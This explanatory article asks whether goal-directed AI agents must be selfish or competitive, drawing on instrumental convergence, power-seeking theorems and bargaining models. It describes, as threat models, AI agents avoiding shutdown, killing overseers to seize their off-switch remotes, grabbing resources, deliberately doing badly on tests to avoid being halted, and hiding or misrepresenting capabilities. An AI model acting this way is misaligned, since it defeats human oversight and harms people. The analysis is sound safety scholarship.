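# Whether artificial agents with distinct goals must be self-interested or competitive

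## What it means for an artificial agent to be self-interested or competitive

An artificial agent is a computer program that chooses and takes actions by itself to bring about some result. Agents with different goals increasingly share the same computers, markets and roads. Some writers hold that any capable agent will look after its own ends and compete with the rest. Others answer that self-interest comes from evolution in people and from design choices in machines, so an artificial agent need not have it.

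Two agents have distinct goals if they rank at least some outcomes differently, and such goals need not be opposed. Suppose a company runs two agents on one server. The first tests new versions of the company's software overnight, and the second prepares the sales figures for the morning. On a quiet night the server has enough memory for both jobs, and both finish. On a busy night the tests can take so much memory that the sales figures come late, so one agent's progress hinders the other's. Each agent's goal is the same on both nights, so distinct goals alone don't make the agents rivals. Anyone who argues that they must be rivals has to add another reason, such as scarcity, a designer's instruction or a disposition left by training.

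### What an agent's utility can be about

Economists and computer scientists usually write an agent's goals as a utility function, which assigns each state of the world a number, higher for states the agent prefers. When the agent does not know which state an action will bring about, it multiplies each state's number by the probability that the action leads to that state and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. The testing agent's function might give 1 to a night on which all the tests finish and 0 to any other night. If the agent finishes with probability 0.8 on half of the memory and 0.95 on all of it, taking all of it has the higher expected utility. Finishing the tests is the agent's final goal, which it wants for its own sake, and memory is an instrumental goal, which it wants only as a means of finishing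 them.

The function also gives no weight to the sales figures, but a designer could have made it subtract half a point for every night the figures come late. If taking all the memory always makes them late, taking it all would score 0.45 and sharing would still score 0.8, so the same maximising agent would share.

A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 is the basis for describing agents as maximising a utility function. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) sets it out in full. If an agent can compare any two outcomes, does not rank them in a circle, and treats gambles over them consistently, then its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. These conditions constrain the form of the agent's preferences but not their content, so an agent could meet all of them while caring only about the fate of a stranger. Whether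 a given language model meets them is a separate question.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown call agents self-interested without meaning that they are egoists. A self-interested agent acts on its own description of which states of the world it likes, and that description can include good things happening to others. For example, a nursing program whose utility is the number of hours a patient sleeps without pain maximises its own utility, but its goal is entirely about someone else's welfare. *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a more ordinary example, taken from Shoham and Leyton-Brown, of a program that buys goods online for its user. The program has to embody the user's preferences and budget, though it may bid against other programs in an auction.

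Everyday English and much of economics use "self-interested" more narrowly. *Preferences, Interdependent*, an encyclopedia entry, contrasts purely self-interested agents with agents whose utility depends on the utility of others. "Selfish" is a better word for this narrower sense, in which an agent's goals give no weight to how others fare. The nursing program is self-interested in the broader sense but not selfish. The testing agent with the original function is selfish, but only in a limited sense, because it gives no weight to its own comfort or survival either.

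A competitive agent tries to gain at a rival's expense or to do better than the rival. It may do the first purely as a means to another goal, as when a testing agent takes memory that a sales agent needed. Trying to do better than a rival requires a shared measure, and utility does not provide one. Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant, or adding any constant to it, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, so saying that one agent's utility is higher than another's means nothing by itself. An agent that wants to be ahead therefore needs a goal about some shared measure, such as points, sales or territory, and maximising utility does not give it such a goal.

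Aggression is distinct from self-interest and competition. An aggressive agent is willing to harm, coerce or disable others to get a result. The testing agent competes with the sales agent when it outbids it for memory, but shutting down the sales agent's process would be aggressive. The nursing program might also shut down another agent's process for its patient's sake, so an agent with unselfish goals can still be aggressive.

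### How far interests conflict

Whether any of this leads to trouble depends on how the agents' payoffs are related. In a zero-sum situation, such as chess, two agents' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one can gain only what the other loses. In a common-interest situation, the agents rank all the outcomes the same way, and their only difficulty is coordinating, as when two drivers must settle on the same side of the road. In a mixed-motive situation, their interests partly agree and partly conflict. The two agents on the server are in a mixed-motive situation because each would like more memory, but both lose if they crash the machine.

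Two agents given the same instruction may not have a common interest. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that two agents who each want a prize only one can win have symmetric goals but rank the outcomes differently. Two teammates who win or lose the prize together have identical goals. By the same reasoning, two copies of one program, each told to finish its own job first, have distinct goals.

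Pure conflict seems to be uncommon. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) consider the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes. In the overwhelming majority, the players have some common interest. Adding a third player usually makes room for cooperation too, if only because two players can join against the third. The count of possible games doesn't measure how often each kind occurs in practice, but Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is relatively rare in the real world as well. Hammond and colleagues judge that the vast majority of real strategic interactions mix common and conflicting interests.

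Machine learning research on multiple agents has focused more on conflict than economics has. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to sort the papers that different fields cite. They found that work on conflicting interests made up about 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning, against 2 per cent in economics. They attribute the difference to two-player zero-sum games being mathematically tractable. The famous chess, Go and poker programs are an unusual sample of artificial agents, because their builders chose competitive games for them to play.

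An agent can also come into conflict with others through loyalty to its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Dafoe and colleagues describe an agent that fully shares its principal's aims as having a relationship of pure common interest with that principal. Such an agent also takes on the principal's conflicts with others. Hammond and colleagues warn that aligning each agent with its own principal is not enough to prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. The two agents on the company's server have the same principal, who can decide which job matters more. If they instead worked for two different customers of a cloud provider, nobody would have such clear authority to decide between the jobs.

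### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a mixed-motive situation that ends badly for both sides. Here, "cooperate" means using no more than half of the server's memory, and "defect" means taking as much as possible. Each cell of the table gives the testing agent's payoff first and the sales agent's second.

| | Sales agent cooperates | Sales agent defects |
|---|---|---|
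| **Testing agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Testing agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the sales agent cooperates, the testing agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the sales agent defects, the testing agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for the testing agent either way, and the same holds for the sales agent, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Neither agent needs to know the other's payoffs to reason this way, and the result is the same for any numbers ranked in the same order.

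The agents in this dilemma need not be selfish, because the payoffs stand for whatever their goals are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) makes the general point that when members of a group rationally pursue their goals, whatever those are, each may do worse than if they had not. If the two agents were nursing programs, each devoted to its own patient, and the payoffs stayed the same, both would be unselfish but would still defect, and each patient would end up with 1 instead of 3. The dilemma remains even when each player acts out of concern for a third party. It might disappear if the players also cared about each other's results, because that would change the payoffs.

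Competitiveness also changes the payoffs, for the worse. Suppose each agent wants only the largest possible lead over the other. Each agent's payoff is then the difference between their scores: 5 for defecting against a cooperator, minus 5 for cooperating against a defector, and 0 when both do the same. This turns a mixed-motive situation into a zero-sum one, and the agents no longer have any reason to prefer 3 each to 1 each.

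A well-known computer tournament shows how much the two aims can differ. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs to play this game against one another, with the same payoffs and 200 rounds per pairing. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the results in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*. Tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, collected the most points, an average of 504 per pairing. It outscored none of its opponents, and its design ensures it never can. The program that outscored the most opponents, twelve, came eleventh on points. Across all fifteen programs, the rankings by points and by wins were not detectably correlated.

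This does not make tit-for-tat the best way to play. When Rapoport and colleagues rearranged the same scores into two-stage tournaments, it won only 11 per cent of them, and another program won 30 per cent. The difference between doing well and beating someone still holds after the rearrangement. Rapoport and colleagues also noticed from the programs' descriptions that most seemed to be attempts to win individual rounds. Axelrod's rules rewarded only the total score, so this competitiveness came from the designers rather than the task.

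### Three readings of "must"

The claim that artificial agents must be self-interested or competitive can mean that simply having goals makes them so. A single possible counterexample would refute a claim this strong. Self-interest in the technical sense does follow from having goals, but trivially, because it only means acting on one's own goals. Selfishness does not follow, as the nursing program shows, nor does competitiveness, as the two agents show on a quiet night. A defender of this reading has to add premises, for instance that resources are always scarce or that the goals have no upper limit.

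"Must" can also mean that agents will probably turn out self-interested unless someone works to prevent it. Imagined counterexamples do little to refute this claim. Testing it requires evidence about how agents behave in practice and how difficult it is to prevent self-interest.

The remaining reading is that builders will choose to make agents self-interested or competitive. This is a prediction about companies, armies and their incentives, and it could be true even if selfishness were neither a logical consequence of having goals nor a default result of training. Law, custom and agreement could still influence the outcome, which they could not do if selfishness were logically necessary.

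Three claims about the sources of self-interest run across these readings:

- **Resources.** Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power, money or energy, so each agent has a reason to count a rival's use of them as a loss. The argument belongs to a family that writers on AI call instrumental convergence, and its supporters put it forward as a necessity or as a default.
- **Commercial and military builders.** Firms and armed forces want to win, and will build or select agents that help them to do so.
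- **Inherited human drives.** Agents take on human ambition, rivalry or fear for their own survival because people supply the material from which they learn. Critics reply that machines lack the evolved drives behind such behaviour.

The claims are independent. Refuting the claim about human drives would not refute the argument from resources, and an agent with no drives might still belong to a firm that is trying to win customers from a competitor.

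### How a language model becomes an agent

Many current agents run on language models. To make one, developers first train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people. The resulting network has no single job and can continue a legal brief, a love letter or a villain's monologue. Developers then shape how it behaves as an assistant or agent, which is called post-training. They train it on examples of the answers they want, and then reward responses that human raters or automatic checks score highly, such as code that passes its tests. Finally, a principal gives the model instructions, and surrounding software runs the model's commands and returns the results to it, repeating this until the task ends.

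Self-interest or competitiveness could enter through text prediction, post-training or instructions. Text prediction exposes the model to every human motive that people have written down, which is the basis for the claim about inherited drives. Post-training might reward an agent for finishing its task regardless of the effect on others, or for beating other agents, but it might equally reward restraint. Hammond and colleagues list undesirable dispositions from human data and from competition as separate risks. The remedies would differ too, since the first risk would call for changes to the training text and the second for changes to the rewards and to how developers and users select among agents. A principal can also make an otherwise accommodating model competitive with a single instruction to win a contract or drive a competitor out of a market. The claim about resources doesn't depend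 on a particular stage, because it requires only that agents have goals, from whatever source, and that a resource they need, such as server memory, is scarce.

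## Why one agent's use of a resource can count as a loss to another

On a busy night the testing agent has a reason to mind the sales agent's use of memory, even though its own utility function ignores the sales figures. The same reasoning applies to many other goals and resources, and it has four steps:

1. An agent can reach most goals more fully, or with more certainty, if it has more computing power, money, energy or other resources.
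2. While another agent is using a unit of a resource, the first agent cannot use that unit.
3. The first agent could have put the unit to work for its own goal.
4. Judged by the first agent's goal, the other agent's use of the unit is therefore worse than the first agent's own use would have been.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) began with a system that envisions the consequences of its actions and takes those it believes most likely to meet its goals. His later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting more of both. These subgoals could lead it to break into computers or rob banks. The robot also benefits from getting resources early,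 because it can use them for longer and gains "a first mover advantage in preventing others from using them".

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, better technology and resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People usually fill out tax returns because doing so serves their other goals, not because they feel an urge to.

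Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about one small volume of space has a use for resources from outside it. The agent could build computers to find better uses for the space, or defences to protect it. His main example, however, is an agent with no serious rivals. He notes that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources, and that strategic considerations might qualify his thesis in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

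### Ten shared units

Suppose agents A and B share 10 units of a resource. If B uses 4 units, A can use at most 6. Whether this is a loss to A depends on A's utility function.

| A's utility | A's score if A uses all 10 | A's score if B uses 4 and A uses 6 | Loss to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| min(*a*, 6) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| *a* + 0.5*b* | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| *a* + 1.5*b* | 10 | 12 | −2, a gain |

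Suppose A and B divide ten units of a resource, and A gets *a* of them. If A's utility is *a*, every unit B uses lowers it by one point. If A's utility is min(*a*, 6), the smaller of *a* and 6, A gains nothing from having more than six units, so B can use four without lowering A's utility. If B used a fifth, A would have only five units and would lose a point.

In the last two rows, B's output is useful to A. For example, B might design faster chips that A can run on. When each unit B uses is worth half a point to A, B's use still lowers A's score, but only by half a point per unit instead of one. When each is worth 1.5 points, A loses one point and gains 1.5 for every unit that moves from A to B, so A does best by letting B have all 10, for a score of 15. The same numbers would apply if A valued B's success for its own sake.

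For B's use to count as a loss to A, several conditions have to hold together:

- The resource is rival, so that one agent's use leaves less for the other. Memory is rival, but a published theorem is not, since both agents can use all of it.
- The resource is scarce, so that there is not enough for both agents' uses.
- A's goal is still unsatisfied with the amount that B leaves.
- B's activity does not help A enough to make up for the lost unit, and A does not value that activity for its own sake.

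Scarcity depends on agents' goals as well as supply. Ten units are enough for two agents if one can use six and the other needs four, but no finite stock is enough for an agent whose utility equals the amount it holds, *a*. The claim that every capable agent will count rivals' use as a loss therefore relies heavily on the assumption that agents' goals can never be satisfied.

A might also dislike B's work in itself. B's activity would then count as a loss to A even if resources were unlimited, because the conflict would come from what A's goal is about rather than from scarcity.

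### The argument as a theorem

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model. Its universe has *n* regions, each in some state. At every time step, a single agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each one. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Each action may change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's total utility is U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ, where each term depends on one region's final state, and the agent picks the feasible strategy with the highest total.

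The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's utility is the same whatever happens there. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in a region that always returns the resources put into it and at some point yields new ones. Solar panels illustrate the idea, because they take energy to build but later pay it back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results:

- Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and the cheap lunch needs only resources that one of the agent's best strategies leaves idle. Then at least one best strategy extracts new resources from that region.
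- If those new resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best strategy extracts resources from the region.
- The same is true of an agent that does care about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to its utility.

The stronger result for an indifferent agent follows from comparing any strategy that extracts nothing from the region with one that adds the cheap lunch and uses the resources gained elsewhere. The region contributes the same constant to both totals, but the other regions contribute more to the second, so the first strategy is not the best.

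Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and leaves the bit permanently disordered. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a bit. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

Suppose two regions each have four bits, all set to 0, and the agent gives one region a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. If it stays within the region it values, it has to burn two bits there to flip the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns all four bits in the other region, it can flip all four in its own and score 4. If the agent gave the other region a positive weight, it would still turn that region's bits into 1s or burn them, so anyone living there who preferred a different pattern would lose it.

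In the ten-unit example, suppose A can take B's 4 units without giving anything up. If A's utility is *a*, every best strategy takes them. If A's utility is min(*a*, 6) and A already has 6 units, it gains nothing by taking B's, so the stronger result doesn't apply. The weaker one still does, because taking them is among A's best strategies. If A gives B no weight, it is then indifferent between taking B's units and leaving them.

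The model contains only one agent that makes choices. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can represent other agents only if this agent can predict the outcome of its actions in a region, whether or not another agent is there. B's resistance would therefore appear as a feature of B's region that makes extraction require more resources. In the model, the agent trades and cooperates as long as that gains it more than taking resources by force or other means.

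The model can be used to answer the suggestion that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. An agent that can always use more energy would still have a use for the energy on Earth, even with more available elsewhere in the solar system. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the biomass on an average square metre holds about 100 million joules more. An agent indifferent to people would leave this energy alone only if collecting it used more resources than it gained. This answer is sound for an agent with an unlimited goal and no concern for people, but the model assumes both and doesn't explain why a real agent would have them.

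In a thought experiment called *Toy model*, several agents with different goals push boxes around a grid. Two weaker agents on the grid carry remote controls that can switch the others off or rewrite their goals. An agent rewarded for every box it delivers has a reason to kill the weaker agents and take their remotes. An agent with the opposite goal also has a reason to do this if the weaker agents threaten its goal. Even an agent built to keep the weaker agents safe might kill one of them if this gave it the power to protect the other.

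The post concedes that its single-agent results are only mildly supportive of convergence and depend on the situation. It finds stronger convergence when several agents compete, but it infers this from what each agent would want and doesn't work out how they would negotiate. The weaker agents in this example are in danger mainly because they hold the remotes, so the example is better evidence about threats than about ordinary resource use.

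### How often real tasks meet the conditions

Many everyday tasks fail at least one of the conditions. The sales agent has no use for memory once the morning's figures are ready. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing technology would delay the delivery, so it would be irrational given that goal. But if another shopper took the last quart, that would count as a loss to the agent. A simple task can therefore meet the conditions for one resource at one moment without giving the agent a reason to want resources in general.

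Tasks with no upper limit meet the conditions much more easily. A program told to maximise an investment fund's return can usually find a use for more capital. Some tasks with a clear end point can also require enormous resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build computers that could search for a proof.

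Bostrom argues that even an explicit limit on a goal might not stop an agent from having a use for more resources. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them and then use further resources to check its count repeatedly. Suppose the first check leaves a 1 per cent chance of error and every later check divides that chance by 100. The second check raises the probability of success by 0.0099 and the third by only 0.000099, but if checking has no downside for the agent, an agent that maximises this probability never stops. In the ten-unit example, A could use a seventh unit to check the other six, so its utility would not quite be min(*a*, 6).

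This reasoning assumes that the agent loses no utility by making a check. If the designer subtracted 0.001 from the agent's utility for each check, the second check would still be worth making but the third would not. Another possible remedy, which the economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956, is an agent that accepts any plan above a set threshold instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is safe, because building a powerful second agent to pursue the goal would also be above the threshold.

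These examples do not show how common each kind of task is. Jobs such as fixing a bug or booking a flight have a natural end point, and a rival's use of a resource would affect them only briefly. Real programs are also not perfect maximisers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that literal maximisation is intractable in any realistic environment, and that their model cannot show when an agent with limited abilities would start to seize resources.

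### Theorems about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a set of theorems in 2021 that do not depend on one particular goal. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, explains and criticises them. The setting is a Markov decision problem, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

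Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the maximum discounted reward an agent can collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts to count only future reward. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. A state therefore has high power if an agent starting there can do well at many different goals.

Turner and colleagues prove that if the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. Here "most" means most of the ways to rearrange the same rewards among the states. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the action that keeps more options open is more often the best one.

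Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently, which is one state, or enter a room with three states and settle in any of them. The agent cares only about which state it ends up in. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four states in 24 orders. In 18 of them the best state is in the room, so the agent avoids shutdown for three-quarters of these reward functions.

The theorems resemble the argument from resources, because an agent with ten units can do anything it could do with six. But Turner and colleagues only conjecture, and do not prove, that when an agent values the distant future almost as much as the present, optimal behaviour tends to involve accumulating resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

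Thorstad challenges this way of counting states with an example called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. An agent in Dreamland does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If there are nine such states and three in the room, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland in three-quarters of the possible rankings of the states. The theorem would then imply that most agents go to Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but the defender would then be giving up the counting method that made shutdown look unattractive. If the defender instead accepts the implication, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

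A more basic objection is that designers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. Thorstad gives the example of someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these four acts would favor another act over helping her, but this is no reason to expect even a moderately moral person to attack her. Thorstad similarly argues that, in the Bit Universe, designers could give a large weight to the region that people occupy.

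Turner and Prasad Tadepalli partly answer the objection about design. They speculate that different reward settings will train different internal goals into an advanced agent, and that most settings will produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what anyone has proved. The Bit Universe also suggests a better reply to the proposal about weights, because a large weight makes the agent fill the region with 1s, whatever pattern its inhabitants would have chosen. Designers would therefore have to capture what people want as well as how much they matter.

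The two sides disagree less about what the theorems prove than about how hard it is to choose an agent's goals well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that designers must either avoid building powerful maximisers or choose the maximisers' goals with care. Thorstad accepts that some judgment is necessary but thinks that showing designers will fail requires a separate argument.

### Useful to have or worth pursuing

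Gallow's main objection is that a resource can be useful to have without being worth the effort of getting it. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take most of their time and would probably fail. Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue resources because resources are useful, and Gallow denies that this follows.

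To test the thesis, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent prefers, and how much it wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants another. In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. This remains true if one action is taking B's units, because the agent might want B to keep them or might dislike the act of taking.

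Gallow finds that randomly drawn desires somewhat favour actions that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

The strongest reply is that agents acquire resources to be in a better position for later decisions, which a one-off decision leaves out. Gallow's own analysis of sequences of decisions gives this reply some support. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of five days and can take only one. If it loses nothing by waiting and each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it will pass up the first prize four times out of five. In many situations, resources allow an agent to wait and choose later.

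However, more choices do not always mean more resources or more safety. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if it survives, it faces the same choice again. A bias towards having more choices later favours playing. Gallow also points out that an action can remain unlikely even when an agent is biased towards it. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably pick neither.

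The two approaches disagree largely because they allow goals to be about different things. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent can be completely indifferent to a region and to how it gets its resources, whereas an agent with randomly drawn desires would almost never be completely indifferent to anything. Real agents probably resemble neither, because developers train them for particular tasks. An agent trained only to increase output could be close to the indifferent case, where the argument from resources is strongest. If its training also gave it even a moderate dislike of taking what others are using, small gains would no longer justify taking it.

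### When a loss is worth fighting over

Even when all the conditions hold, the argument shows only that B's use is suboptimal by A's goal. Suppose an attempt to seize B's 4 units succeeds with probability *p*, raises A's utility by L if it succeeds, and reduces A's utility by *c* whether or not it succeeds. The attempt is worth making only if *p* × L is greater than *c*. With utility *a*, a one-half chance of success and a *c* of 3, the expected gain is only 2, so A does better to leave B alone. A would also have to compare the attempt with its other options, such as offering B a trade.

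The gain can be small even for an agent that is never satisfied. Suppose A's utility is the square root of *a*, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Going from six units to ten then raises A's utility only from about 2.45 to 3.16, and a loss of 1 unit of utility from the attempt would deter A even if success were certain. If A's utility is min(*a*, 6), the gain is zero, so any loss of utility from the attempt would deter it.

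Almost anything can be suboptimal in this weak sense. Gallow remarks that birthday candles would be instrumentally valuable to an agent that could get them without giving anything up, but nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will collect them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems also concern resources whose extraction yields at least as much as it uses. They do not establish how often that will be true when another capable agent is already using the resource and can defend it.

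## When rival claims lead to conflict, trade or restraint

When two agents fight over a resource, both use up time, energy and equipment they could have put to work. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the same observation about states. Because both sides lose lives and resources in a war, there should usually be some division of a disputed territory that both prefer to fighting, and he asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. His model doesn't require either side to care about the other, so it also fits two programs that each pursue only their own tasks.

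### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, whoever wins. On average, A can expect p − c_A from a fight and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. A peaceful split that gives A a share x and B the rest is better than fighting for both sides when

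p − c_A < x < p + c_B

This range is as wide as the two sides' losses from fighting combined, so it exists whenever fighting destroys anything of value. If p is 0.6 and fighting destroys 0.1 for each side, A can expect 0.5 from a fight and B can expect 0.3. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than fighting. The testing and sales agents on the company's server might fight by repeatedly shutting down each other's processes, losing work with every shutdown.

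The range of splits that both sides prefer to a fight disappears if each side wants only the largest possible lead over the other, just as the gain from mutual cooperation did in the prisoner's dilemma. With the same numbers, a fight gives A an average lead of 0.2. A therefore prefers a split only if A's share is above 0.6, and B prefers it only if A's share is below 0.6.

### Peace on unequal terms

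The range of peaceful splits can also leave one side with almost nothing. If A would win a fight with probability 0.98 and each side's cost of fighting is 0.01, A can expect 0.97 from a fight and B only 0.01. Both would therefore accept any split that gives A between 0.97 and 0.99 and leaves B the rest. Fearon shows that if A can impose a division and knows exactly what B would fight over, A does best to take as much as B will accept without fighting, which here is 0.99.

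*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a related model to study bargaining between people and a powerful AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks broke down, which can be much less than it had before they met. If B held the whole prize until A arrived, B's share could fall from 1 to 0.01 without a fight, under an agreement B had good reason to accept.

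In Mohseni's model, people do well under an AI that gives no weight to their welfare only if it needs what they supply or they can impose losses on it. Suppose people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and that this fifth is also enough to keep them working. An AI that can produce only 70 per cent of its full output without people does better to give up the fifth and keep 80 per cent, while an AI that can produce 90 per cent without them does better to keep everything. Making either AI ten times as productive would not change its choice, because its output with people and its output without them would both grow tenfold.

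People facing the second AI could still keep their fifth if they could threaten it with losses worth more than a tenth of its full output. But the same damage is a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's output. Competition among people can also weaken their position. If several identical groups can supply the same labour, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

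AI might make the economy so productive that a tiny share of it would be plenty for everyone. Mohseni accepts that growth makes people cheaper to satisfy, but points out that this doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to satisfy them. Mohseni also assumes, without showing, that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. People might keep their leverage if new tasks for them keep appearing.

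### Private information

Fearon's model doesn't by itself explain why anyone ever fights. One of his explanations is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has reasons to hide or misrepresent them.

Suppose again that p is 0.6 and A's cost is 0.1, but A doesn't know B's cost. A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is 0.1 and a 60 per cent chance that it is 0.3. If A demands 0.7, B accepts either way. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if its cost is 0.3, and otherwise they fight, which is worth 0.5 to A. The larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 to A on average, which is more than 0.7, so A makes it and accepts a 40 per cent risk of a fight. B could try to prevent this by announcing that its cost is 0.1, but it would want to announce that even if its cost were 0.3, so A learns nothing from it.

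Proving that one has an advantage can also reduce it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the Russian forces and a plan based on it. Fearon argues that Japanese leaders couldn't correct the Russian estimate, because Russia had no reason to believe mere claims, and explaining the plan would have made it less likely to work.

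Software agents could find some of this easier. Two programs can keep logs that neither can alter, or submit their code to a checking program that reports only the fact in dispute. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest such a checker in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. It would reveal agents' utility functions and nothing else about their programming. The agents on the server might settle most arguments about need with a record of how much memory each job used on previous nights.

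*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent can misreport its priority or its need for a shared resource. Many facts about an agent are harder to check than its memory use. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that information failures are especially likely between people and AI with broadly human abilities. People struggle to measure what such systems can do and to interpret how they work, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. Hammond and colleagues expect that, as agents become more capable, incentives to keep information private will become a bigger obstacle than limits on communication.

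Mohseni describes how a capable AI that wants to keep running has a reason to do badly on tests if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. This is true even of an AI that shares people's goals, provided it values continuing to run and can hide its ability easily enough. Doing badly on purpose would therefore be no evidence of whether its goals were dangerous.

An agent might also have reason not to make itself transparent. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and raids only the surrounding fields if it can't tell. An agent that can never lie will announce when its castle is strong, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak. If the agent loses 10 points when the castle is destroyed and 2 when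 the fields are raided, it loses 5 points on average if it can't lie, but only 2 if it can.

Disclosure is also risky because the other side may use what it learns. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but after inspecting it no longer needs to buy it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) treats this as a basic difficulty for AI agents too, since they cannot credibly promise not to exploit what they have seen. Overall, software seems to have an advantage over people when the disputed fact is narrow and easy to record, but it may well be at a disadvantage when the dispute is about what a large neural network wants or can do.

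### Promises that nobody can enforce

Bargaining can fail even when neither side has private information. Dafoe and colleagues note that the players in the prisoner's dilemma already know everything about the game, so better communication would not help them. They need a way to commit to cooperating.

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. The same can happen in the bargaining model if attacking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 in an open fight, 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and each side's cost is still 0.1. A will then hold back only if its share is above 0.65, and B will hold back only if A's share is below 0.55. No share meets both conditions,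 although many would leave both sides better off than an open fight.

A change in relative strength can have the same effect. If A expects to be much stronger next year, it can promise to keep treating B generously, but B knows that A will be able to demand more by then, so B may attack now. Fearon stresses that B may do this even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because the peace it would have to accept may be bad enough.

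In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) calculates how large a shift in power must be to cause a war. If fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, and both sides value the future almost as much as the present, the declining side attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d) in a single round. If d is 0.1, a rise of about 11 percentage points is enough. A slower rise gives the sides more chance to adjust their bargain. Powell also argues that a side might fight if defending against a rival forever would use up more resources than trying once to remove it.

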